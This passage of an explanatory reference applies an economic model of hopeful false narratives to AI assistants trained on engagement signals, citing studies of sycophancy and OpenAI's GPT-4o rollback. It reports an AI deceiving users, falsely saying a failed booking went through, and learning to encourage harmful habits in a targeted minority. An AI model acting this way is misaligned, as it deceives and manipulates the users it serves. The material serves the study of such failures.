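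The example is "whac-a-mole" between police and criminals. A city can send its spare officers to the north side or the south side, and the policy succeeds if crime breaks out where the officers are. Early indicators point to one side. If the officers go there, some criminals move to the other side. Suppose that crime is then equally likely to break out on either side, but that it always breaks out on the indicated side if the officers go to the other one. An honest news source would report the indicators accurately, voters would support sending officers where they point, and the policy would succeed half the time.

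A source that wants hopeful voters does best to misreport the indicators a quarter of the time, whichever way they point, and to say that only the indicators matter. Officers then go to the side not indicated a quarter of the time, and crime breaks out on the indicated side 62.5% of the time overall. Voters take this as the chance of crime there wherever the officers go. Allowing for the errors in the reports, they expect the policy to succeed 56.25% of the time, but it succeeds only 37.5% of the time.

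In general, if β is the strength of the displacement effect (0.5 above, and always between one third and 1), an honest source gives a success rate of 1 − β. The deceptive source raises the expected rate to (1 + β)²/(8β) by sending the wrong report with probability (3β − 1)/(4β). At β = 0.8, the deceptive source sends the wrong report about 44% of the time, and voters expect success about half the time, whereas honest reporting would produce success a fifth of the time.

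Here the fatalistic story is the hopeful one, because it implies that criminals won't react. The news is noisy but not optimistic, because it errs equally often in both directions. A researcher who looked only for empowering stories and rosy reports would miss this kind of deception.

When preferences are separable in the outcome, the payoff is v(t, a) + w(y), and honesty is always optimal. Every narrative in the model gets the overall frequency of each outcome right, and people also know how states and actions go together. They therefore estimate both parts of the payoff correctly on average, so a false narrative can't raise the average payoff they expect. The founder's preferences would be separable if she wanted the satisfaction of coming first and didn't care what it paid. Rivals might still crowd into strong markets, but overlooking them wouldn't raise her average hopes. The American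 dream therefore raises average hopes only if the value of success varies with circumstances, as well as the chance of it.

Together, these results cover preferences that are separable in at least one of the three variables. Eliaz and Spiegler offer no general result for preferences that are separable in none of them, such as those of a founder whose salary rises and falls with demand for apps.

### What happens when some users know the causes

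The 2024 version also adds a share L of rational users, who know the true causes and want the highest real payoff. The remaining users accept whatever story the platform tells. Eliaz and Spiegler show that the platform can do its best by offering everyone the same mixture, so it has no need to separate the two groups. (Users who differ in their costs are another matter, which the next section takes up.)

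The example uses the same chances of coming first as before. When L is small, the platform keeps the empowering narrative and reports weak markets as strong with frequency

q₀ = min{ 1, √((1 − L)/(2c)) − 1 }

With c = 0.25, this falls from 41% when there are no rational users to 34% when they make up a tenth of the audience. False good news harms both groups equally, because everyone launches after a good report and loses the same amount on wasted launches. But the inflated success rate raises only the believers' hopes, so as their share falls, the platform gains less hope from bias that does the same harm. At L = 0.1, the average payoff received rises from 0.073 to 0.082, and everyone benefits equally.

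When L is close to 1, the platform gives fully accurate news and switches to the fatalistic narrative. Believers then never launch, so the accurate news doesn't help them. They see rational founders succeeding in strong markets and assume they have the same chance without doing anything. At L = 0.9, they expect an average of 0.225, nearly twice the 0.125 that rational users expect, but receive nothing.

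Eliaz and Spiegler don't work out what happens in between. By this reference's calculation from their formulas, with c = 0.25 the false good news shrinks steadily as the share of rational users rises and reaches zero when half the users are rational, at which point the platform switches to the fatalistic story.

This last result is hard to take literally in the founder's case, since nobody believes she can be first to market with an app she never launches. It is more believable for the amateur investor, whose portfolio might well rise if he left it alone, or for a school student who thinks good colleges admit people like him anyway. The model doesn't limit how implausible a narrative can be, but a real assistant would face a limit, which would probably be stricter with more knowledgeable users.

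### Which questions to assistants fit

For any request for advice, the conditions suggest asking whether good circumstances make success more valuable and whether they also make it harder to achieve. The American dream requires both. The table sorts some typical questions by these two criteria. The sorting is this reference's interpretation, and Eliaz and Spiegler discuss only the first two cases.

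| Question | Good circumstances | Value of success | Chance of success | What would raise hopes most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I launch this product? | Strong demand | Higher | Lower, because of rivals | Empowering story, probably with rosy news |
| How hard should I work to get into a top college? | High pay for graduates | Higher | Lower, because colleges are more selective | Empowering story, probably with rosy news |
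| Should I retrain for a well-paid job? | High pay in that occupation | Higher | Lower, because more people apply | Empowering story, probably with rosy news |
| How should I revise for an exam with a fixed pass mark? | Good teaching | About the same | Higher | Honesty |
| Will these exercises help my knee? | A mild injury | About the same | Higher | Honesty |
| Can I repair this washing machine? | A simple fault | About the same | Higher | Honesty |

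The first three all involve other people who want the same prize, but having more use for a knee doesn't make it heal more slowly.

A question's topic is only a rough guide to its structure. A question about an exam would move into the first group if the exam is graded on a curve and the subject leads to highly paid work. So would a patient's question about getting into the best clinic, if that clinic has the longest waiting list. Other questions resemble whac-a-mole. A parent who asks which app to block on a child's phone would feel more hopeful if the assistant described the child's habits as fixed, but the child may switch to another app.

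Questions in the first group are probably a small part of what assistants do. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of conversations with Claude in March and April 2026 asked for personal guidance. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Careers and finance, where competition and market prices matter most, made up about 2% of all conversations, and not every question about them belongs in the first group.

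Claude's sycophancy was also concentrated elsewhere. Anthropic found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The relationship rate may be higher partly because users disagreed with Claude more often in those conversations, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. These figures don't test the news model, because the classifier measured excessive praise and unwillingness to disagree, not false claims about what causes success. But they suggest that most of the flattery users encounter has some other source.

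The table also makes the test proposed at the start of this reference more specific. If tuning on engagement works through hopeful expectations, it should make an assistant overstate users' control in questions about crowded markets but not in questions about knees and washing machines, where overstating control would tend to lower hopes. An equal increase in overstatement for both kinds of question would suggest a general habit of encouragement.

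## What changes when users differ, providers compete and answers are personalised?

So far every user has found it equally hard to act and heard the same story. When Eliaz and Spiegler let this difficulty vary, a platform's best strategy is to tell different users different things. Those who find it easy to act may still hear that success is up to them, while those who find it hard hear that acting would make no difference. Competition between news outlets improves the news but doesn't get rid of the false stories.

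### One record for everyone

The platform now offers a menu of pairs, each made up of a story and a signal function, and each user picks the pair that makes her most hopeful. Eliaz and Spiegler imagine people trying several outlets, noticing how each one makes them feel and gradually settling on the one whose illusion feels best, rather than weighing up causal models.

Everyone's results go into the same record, which creates a difficulty for the platform. A user who accepts a false story applies it to data that all the other users helped produce, so when one group changes its behaviour, another group's story becomes more or less attractive. Eliaz and Spiegler call this a data externality.

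The school student deciding how hard to work for college is a better example than the founder, because the fatalistic story is easier to believe in his case. Suppose half of all students hardly mind extra work, and the other half dislike it about as much as they value the prize. When degrees pay well, students who work get into a top college half the time and the rest never do. When degrees pay badly, getting in is worth nothing. Given the true story and accurate news, the first group works whenever degrees pay well and expects an average payoff of about 0.25, while the second group never works and expects a payoff of zero.

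Now the platform also offers the fatalistic story, which says that only conditions matter. When degrees pay well, a quarter of all students get in, because half of them work and half of those succeed. A student who believes the fatalistic story takes that quarter as his own chance, whether or not he works. Degrees pay well half the time, so he expects 0.125 without working. The second group prefers this to nothing, and the first group prefers its 0.25. Total hope has gone up, and the students who kept the true story have lost nothing, because their beliefs don't depend on what anyone else does.

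The second group's hope comes entirely from the first group's successes, so the fatalistic story couldn't raise hopes when all users were alike.

Proposition 4 makes the point general. It requires some users for whom the cheapest action is always best and others for whom a costlier one is sometimes best. Every optimal menu then contains a false story. Good conditions no longer have to make success harder, so the result reaches questions where honesty was the most hopeful policy for identical users, such as whether exercises will help a knee. Suppose 80% of people who do the exercises recover, as do 40% of those who don't, and half of all patients find the exercises too much trouble. Overall, 60% recover. A reluctant patient will feel better if he hears that 60% of these injuries heal and that exercise has nothing to do with it, though his own chance is 40%. (The knee figures are this reference's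 own illustration.)

### What a single platform offers

Proposition 5 uses the American dream example again, with users' costs spread between 0 and 1. To keep the problem manageable, Eliaz and Spiegler allow only two messages and assume that the platform always reports good conditions correctly. The best menu then sorts users by cost into at most three groups.

| Cost of acting | Story | News | What users do |
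|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Empowering | Optimistic bias | Act after good news |
| Middle | True | More accurate | Act after good news |
| High | Fatalistic or denial | Makes no difference | Never act |

Everyone who believes the empowering story gains equally from its inflated success rate. But rosy news also leads people to act in bad conditions, which hurts them more when acting is more burdensome. Users who find acting moderately burdensome therefore prefer the true story with more accurate news. Those who find it very burdensome never act, so they prefer whichever story has the best outcome for people who do nothing.

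The low or the middle group can be empty, and the middle group tends to lose members to both the denial story and the empowering story. When the denial story draws away some of the middle group's members who find acting hardest, the people who still act have rosier news on average and act more often in bad conditions. Success is easy in those conditions, so the success rate among people who act rises. This makes the empowering story more attractive, and more of the middle group adopts it. They too begin to act in bad conditions, which adds successes to the record and makes denial more attractive in turn.

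By Proposition 6, if success is common enough in bad conditions, the middle group disappears and the platform always reports good conditions, so its reports carry no information. Users below a cost threshold hear the empowering story and always act, and users above it hear the denial story and never act.

Claim 2 shows that the numbers needn't be extreme. Take f₀ = 1 and f₁ = 0.5, as before, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone below the threshold works whether or not degrees pay, so half of them get in when degrees pay well and all of them when degrees pay badly, or 75% overall. A believer in the empowering story expects 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, less his cost. If a share k of students work, then 0.75k of all students get in, and a believer in denial expects half of that, 0.375k, at no cost. The student at the threshold has cost k and finds the two equally attractive:

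0.375 − k = 0.375k, so k = 3/11, or about 27%.

Out of 2,200 students, 600 work and 450 of them get in. The platform can truthfully tell the workers that 75% of students who work get in. It can also truthfully tell the other 1,600 that about one student in five gets in overall, even though none of them will. The two groups end up with opposite beliefs about effort, both drawn from the same record, and neither learns anything about whether degrees will pay.

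Under a different distribution of costs, the best menu can again provide information. If f₀ is less than 2f₁ and nearly everyone's cost is close to a single value between f₀ − f₁ and f₁, the best menu gives accurate news together with the true story to people whose cost is below a threshold, and the fatalistic story to people above it.

### What competition changes

In the competitive version, there are many outlets, each too small to affect the record of everyone's past results, so each takes that record as fixed. An outlet targets one type of user and gives that user as much hope as it can.

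By Proposition 7, at least one false story survives because, as before, people who don't want to act can still draw hope from those who do. Competing outlets, however, no longer gain from biased news. A single platform gained from overly optimistic reports because they led people to act in bad conditions and so raised the success rate it could quote. A small outlet can't change that rate, so its false reports only lead its own users to waste effort. Any competitive outcome can therefore also occur with fully accurate news.

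For the American dream example, Proposition 8 gives an essentially unique outcome. Users whose cost of acting is below a threshold c̄ get the true story and act only in good conditions. Users with higher costs get the fatalistic story and never act. The threshold solves c̄ = f₁(1 − G(c̄)), where G(c̄) is the share of users with costs below c̄. With evenly spread costs and f₁ = 0.5, this becomes c̄ = 0.5(1 − c̄), so c̄ = 1/3.

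The next table compares the outcomes in the student example. The thresholds and the 0.139 come from Eliaz and Spiegler, and the other figures were calculated for this reference.

| | Who works, and when | Average payoff expected | Average payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|
| True story and accurate news for all | Costs below 1/2, when degrees pay well | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Single platform | Costs below 3/11, always | 0.139 | 0.031 |
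| Competing outlets | Costs below 1/3, when degrees pay well | 0.111 | 0.056 |

Competition restores most of the lost payoff. But students whose costs are between 1/3 and 1/2 are still worse off than they would be with honest assistants. They would gain by working when degrees pay well, but they don't work because they believe the fatalistic story.

Claim 3 shows that competition can leave some people worse off than a monopoly does. In Eliaz and Spiegler's example, success is rare in good conditions (f₁ = 0.01) and very common in bad ones, and most costs are tiny. Under competition, users with costs just above 0.0026 are needlessly fatalistic, so they never act and receive nothing. A monopolist would tell the same people that success is up to them, and they would always act. Their effort would be wasted half the time, but it would earn them about 0.005 on average before costs, which is more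 than their costs.

### Which case do assistants resemble?

By market share, assistants fall somewhere between the two. ChatGPT had 46.4% of global users at the end of May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower figures in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026). ChatGPT had 56.6% of web visits in October, according to Similarweb estimates in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), and over 81% of sessions in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). These shares can change quickly. ChatGPT's share of app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Fortune (2026).

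Many people have tried several assistants, but few use more than one regularly. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The shares for seven products in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) add up to 116% of adults, or roughly two products per chatbot user. But Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), which counted only apps that people opened at least five times in a month, found that 86% of American users had one, 11% had two and 3% had three or more. In three of the four pairings that Apptopia examined, people who tried a rival app then spent more time with the app they already had. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%.

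The two cases in the model differ in whether the outlet benefits from changing the record, rather than in market share itself. The monopolist biases its news because it benefits from that change, and a small outlet doesn't benefit. An assistant learns from one user's reaction to one answer. If the founder launches in a weak market and comes first, she slightly improves the success rate that later founders will hear about, but her thumbs-up doesn't reflect that. A live test comparing two groups of users misses this effect too, because both groups draw on the same record. The learning algorithm that Eliaz and Spiegler have in mind could detect such effects only if it kept its policy steady for the years that launches take to succeed or fail. A company with nearly all the users could therefore still tune its assistant as if it were one small outlet among many.

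If so, the most hopeful answer is now a false story with accurate news. Suppose the record contains as many launches in weak markets as in strong ones, because most founders never had good information. With f₀ = 1, f₁ = 0.5 and a launch cost of 0.25, 75% of past launchers came first. If an assistant tells the empowering story and reports demand accurately, its user expects an average payoff of 0.25, twice the 0.125 she would expect from an honest assistant. If it also reported 41% of weak markets as strong, she would expect only about 0.20, because she would allow for the wasted launches and the 75% would not change. (These figures are this reference's own calculation.)

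The empowering story would also lose its power eventually. If every founder got accurate news, they would launch new companies only in strong markets, and the success rate in the record would fall towards the true 50%. The fatalistic story would persist, because it depends only on some people acting and others not.

All this assumes that users choose the assistants that give them the most hopeful answers. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a related idea, that the market rewards flattery. Their 1,500 participants made incentivised choices in tasks such as investing and forecasting, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though that result was statistically weak. Across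 54 other models from eight companies, there was no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

The experiment's results also conflict with the polarisation in the model. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning, yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Even the more sycophantic version didn't push them further apart than having no chat, probably because its answers still contained useful information. But agreeing with someone's leaning is different from telling her a hopeful story about what causes success, and users might tire of agreement without tiring of hopeful stories.

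### When the assistant chooses the story

News readers choose an outlet, whereas a personalised assistant tailors its answer to each user's question using the information it has about her. Eliaz and Spiegler don't solve this case, but some conclusions follow from the results they prove.

A provider that assigns stories can produce at least as much total hope as one that offers a menu, because it can give people what they would have picked. Proposition 4 therefore still holds: if a menu containing only the true story isn't the best menu, giving everyone the true story can't be the best assignment. The thresholds change, however. In the student example, a provider that cared about total hope could tell the empowering story to everyone with costs below 3/8, rather than only those below 3/11. The extra students would have preferred denial, but by working they would add successes to the record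 and raise the hopes of the students who still hear the denial story. By this reference's calculation, total expected payoff would rise from 0.139 to 0.158 and the payoff received would fall from 0.031 to 0.023. Some other assignment might produce even more hope.

That provider would need to take the record into account. An assistant tuned on one reaction at a time would give each user whatever makes her most hopeful, as competing outlets do. It hardly matters that its users can't choose, because they would have chosen the same thing. This is the strongest reason to rely on the competitive results, provided the assistant can identify which users find the action burdensome.

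Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion about personalisation. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* models providers with interests of their own, such as a drug company whose assistant advises doctors. If each provider can treat each user separately, and some weighted mix of the providers' interests matches each user's, competition gives every user nearly the best advice that the providers' shared information allows. If each provider must treat all users alike, it can happen that nobody learns anything useful. Users in this model understand what they are getting and choose the provider that brings them the highest real payoff, whereas Eliaz and Spiegler's users choose the one that gives them the most hope. Personalised competition gives people more of whatever they select for, so the two theories disagree mainly about how users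 choose.

Good evidence shows that assistants adapt to individual users, often for the worse. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then asked five models for advice on conflicts in which online readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. When a model was given a memory profile built from a student's conversations, the share of answers that found no fault with the person asking rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In a separate test, political explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views.

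The effect persists in some newer models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages that called for some disagreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the (synthetic) user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Even without a profile, the models gave in 34% of the time to users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it.

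The way an assistant stores past conversations can also affect how often it adopts a user's mistaken views. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view and later asked the model a question on the same subject. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it used Mem0, a commercial memory system that stores short extracts. The extracts tended to keep the user's belief but omit the context that corrected it. If a founder once remarked that launching probably wouldn't change anything, an assistant could treat that opinion as a fact about her when it answers her questions months later.

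These experiments show that assistants can tell different people different things, as the model requires. They don't show that assistants do this to raise hopes. The studies measured agreement, and none varied how burdensome an action was for the user.

The model's most unusual prediction is about how answers change with what a user stands to lose by acting. Suppose two founders ask about the same market. One has savings and no dependants, and the other has a mortgage and two small children. An honest assistant would tell both the same thing about how launching affects their chances, and might add that it isn't worth the risk for the second. An assistant tuned on hope would tell the second founder that launching would make no difference, because people in her position do about as well either way. This answer is kind and spares her a hard decision, but it is false. Safety reviewers could easily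 mistake it for caution, since they tend to look for assistants that push people into risks.

Ordinary sycophancy could produce the same answer, because people who find an action costly usually lean against it, and an agreeable assistant would go along with them. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to include users who face high costs but are eager to launch, and users who face low costs but are reluctant. A sycophantic assistant should agree with whatever the user already leans towards, whereas an assistant that is offering hope should vary its claims about control with the user's costs.

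## Do engagement signals reward hopeful expectations?

The predictions so far all assume that users who feel more hopeful also produce more of the reactions that companies record. Eliaz and Spiegler supported this assumption for news outlets by citing research that people choose news partly by what they would like to believe, and a television executive's remark that Americans wanted more optimism after September 11. They suggest that a learning algorithm may find the right mixture without anyone intending it, but such an algorithm increases whichever measure the company chooses. Training on thumbs-up will make answers more hopeful if hopeful users press it more often, while training on the number of messages will make answers more worrying if worried users send more of them.

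Beliefs can also please people for reasons unrelated to hope. Eliaz and Spiegler distinguish prospective preferences, which concern the future, from retrospective ones, which concern the past, such as wanting to believe one was in the right in a quarrel. Their model covers only prospective preferences. The founder might be equally pleased to read that her app will probably succeed and that she was right to resign before telling her husband. Either answer could earn a thumbs-up, but only the one about the app raises her anticipatory utility.

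### What each signal reflects

The table gives this reference's own judgement of what five common signals reflect for someone like the founder. "Need" means she still has a problem to solve, and "usefulness" means the answer improved her decision.

| Signal | Hope | Enjoyment | Need | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Probably | Yes | Little | Only what she can judge on the spot |
| Further message | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Often the reverse |
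| Session length | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Often the reverse |
| Return visit | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, where results come quickly |
| Subscription | Weakly | Partly | Yes | Yes, averaged over many tasks |

A thumbs-up is the best candidate for a measure of hope, because the founder gives it on purpose and soon after reading the answer. But when Nie and colleagues trained models to predict how people chatting with Meta's AI characters would react, they found that users tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and save it for the final, concrete answer. The prediction model therefore favoured long answers over questions. That is a serious fault in the founder's case, since an assistant that doesn't know her city or her rivals has to ask before it can give her realistic odds. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the characters were thanking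 them and wishing them good night, so pleasantries appeared to cause the approval. Neither pattern is related to hope, but both could make an assistant more ingratiating and less careful.

A further message is harder to interpret. The founder might write again because the answer excited her and she wants a launch plan, or because it was vague or frightened her. If the answer settled the matter, she would probably close the app. Session length has the same problem because it adds up these messages. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more. Either way, long sessions are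 poor evidence that users feel hopeful.

Return visits are the signal closest to what Eliaz and Spiegler have in mind. Users also have time to learn more facts before they return. Someone who asked how to repair a washing machine will know by the next day whether the advice worked, so return visits reward accuracy in that case. The founder will have to wait a year or two to learn whether the answer was right.

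Return visits might favour telling a founder to launch even if hope had no effect. A founder who has resigned to build an app has new questions every day about code, customers and tax, while one who kept her job has few. An assistant that talks people into demanding projects therefore gains heavy users, whatever they expect from the project. No study cited here separates this effect from the effect of hope, and a company looking only at return rates could not tell them apart.

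Users subscribe for everything the assistant does, so a single hopeful answer will barely affect whether they renew. Renewal is also the signal tied to the most revenue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a report that the rate at which subscribers left remained a challenge for OpenAI. Users probably do cancel over poor work on everyday tasks. But cancellations are a weak check on optimistic business advice, because a founder on a monthly plan would renew a dozen times or more before learning how her app had done.

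### An early simulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what such training might do, before companies had described their own experience in any detail. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

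In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly to hearing about it, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had gone through. This gave the user false hope without a false story about causes, and it was rewarded only because the simulated conversation ended before the date of travel. The same training also taught the assistant to discourage users. After a failed booking, it sometimes asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in such weather, which lowered expectations of the trip and was rewarded because it steered the conversation away from the error. Training on approval produced whichever kind of false statement most easily earned a good rating, whether or not it was hopeful.

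Williams and colleagues also simulated therapy-like conversations in which most users rewarded honest advice and a small minority rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encourage their harmful habits, while treating everyone else properly. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. Using another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the assistant learned subtler forms of manipulation.

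The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its model was far weaker than current ones, and the researchers wrote weaknesses into the simulated users' instructions, so the study can't show how often real users reward such behaviour. It does support the idea that a provider can arrive at a manipulative policy without anybody designing one, which Eliaz and Spiegler could only suggest.

### Meta's social characters

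*CharacterFlywheel*, from March 2026, is the most detailed public record of a company tuning a chat model for engagement. Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and Meta deployed the other eight afterwards.

For each new version, Meta ran a week-long test on randomly chosen users, typically giving the new model to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%. It measured breadth, which is how regularly people in each group used the characters and resembles return visits. It also measured depth, which is how much people used the characters, counting only those who used them at all, and resembles session length. Seven of the eight deployed models improved on the model they were tested against, and the largest gains were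 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The share of answers that a language model judged positive in sentiment rose from about 45% for the first version to about 60% for the fifteenth. The share with a preachy tone fell from roughly 25% to under 18%.

These changes don't establish that users reward optimism, because several other things changed too. The characters began to generate pictures, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% in one version and contributed to a further 2.1% in the next. They also refused fewer harmless requests and kept better to their assigned personalities. The main influence on training was paid annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they found them. A trait can also spread without being rewarded. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour answers containing them. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2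 to 0.48 during training, because the chat model copied and amplified the style of the earlier turns in each conversation. Cheerfulness might have spread in a similar way.

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta released it to a test group, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, saying that training had pushed the chat model towards kinds of answer that the reward model scored highly but had too few examples of to score reliably. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Afterwards the team treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%.

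This failure shows a gap between the news model and actual practice. Eliaz and Spiegler's platform maximises what its audience really feels, whereas a company maximises a prediction of how users will react. If the company optimises hard enough, it gets answers that score well on the prediction but bore users. The prediction isn't very accurate, either. Meta's reward models matched the annotator's choice about 60% of the time when a single annotator had judged each pair of answers, and a little over 70% of the time when three annotators had agreed. Training on such a rough prediction is unlikely to reach an exact optimum, such as reporting 41% of weak markets as strong, and may produce some flattery that users never wanted.

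Nie and colleagues also decided against training the chat model directly on predicted user reactions, and used the predictions only to help choose training examples. Besides the timing problems with the thumbs-up, they found that the ratio of good to bad reactions varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a prediction model could do well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the answer. The model also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns, and gave high scores to answers when the user was already in a good mood, regardless of the answers' quality.

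Social characters are a different product from task assistants. As Nie and colleagues note, people expect an assistant to be knowledgeable and truthful, but they talk to a character for entertainment and company. Someone chatting with an invented pirate isn't judging a market and often has no decision to make, so she has no payoff to hope for after the conversation ends. Meta's results are good evidence that a company can raise engagement by tuning a chat model, but very weak evidence about whether hopeful expectations caused the increase.

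### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT is a better case for the founder's purposes because people do ask it for business advice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model. The training included, for the first time, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

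A week after the release, OpenAI said it had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Together, it said, they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and user feedback had probably added to the problem because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries more bluntly that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

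Engagement also influenced which version OpenAI released. Engineers had prepared many candidates and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the objection rested on testers' impressions. The company relied on the user test results instead and released HH, which it later called the wrong decision.

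Thumbs-up and return signals both favoured a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, an ordinary assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Some of the model's behaviour is consistent with those users rewarding hope. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI also said that the model had urged impulsive actions, which an empowering story would encourage.

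OpenAI also reported that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions, which tuning for hope does not explain well. An assistant tuned to produce hope would try to talk a doubtful founder out of her doubts, whereas one tuned to agree would share them. Tuning for agreement explains everything OpenAI listed, but nobody has published an analysis of the answers that would settle the matter. The reports also did not mention claims that success depends only on the user's own effort.

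Users' reactions also changed with exposure. The test groups had liked HH, but once everyone had it, ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately complained, though they may not have been the same people who tested it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. If that is right, the initial pleasure of unearned praise wears off, and users in a longer test would have preferred a different model. The version that OpenAI restored was not a clean comparison, however, because it dated from late March and was among the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded had become too sycophantic.

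### What OpenAI has said and done since

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention, and that it cared more about whether they had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

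In the same post, OpenAI said that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It also said it expects people to subscribe if ChatGPT has helped them. By this account, OpenAI measures success by return visits and subscriptions rather than session length. A company spokesperson later described the aim as "healthy engagement". Whether this differs from optimising for engagement depends on why people return. If they return because the last answer worked, the goals of company and user coincide, as OpenAI claims. But they might return because the answer made them feel good, and the return rate is the measure that helped HH win.

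Later reports describe growing pressure to raise these numbers. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red". According to a Wall Street Journal account of his memo, cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, he wanted "better use of user signals".

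According to a published extract of the newspaper article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they picked. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users were evidently rewarding something those tests didn't measure, possibly warmth, clarity, hope or practical help.

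A company can meet a target for daily users with new features or faster answers, without making return visits a training reward. Public accounts don't establish whether OpenAI trains its current models on return visits, but they do show that user preferences still influence tone. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that while developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 it had considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. The same article covered GPT-4o's retirement that February, when devoted users begged Altman to keep it. One wrote that every model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it, and added, "He understood." Someone that attached to a model will return to it, but this user was describing feeling loved and understood, not getting hopeful predictions.

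### Do people go back to assistants that affirm them?

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) also focuses mainly on feeling understood. It reports five experiments with 3,075 participants. The researchers instructed the same model, a version of GPT-4o, to support the user's views (affirming), avoid taking sides (neutral) or, in some experiments, question what the user said (challenging).

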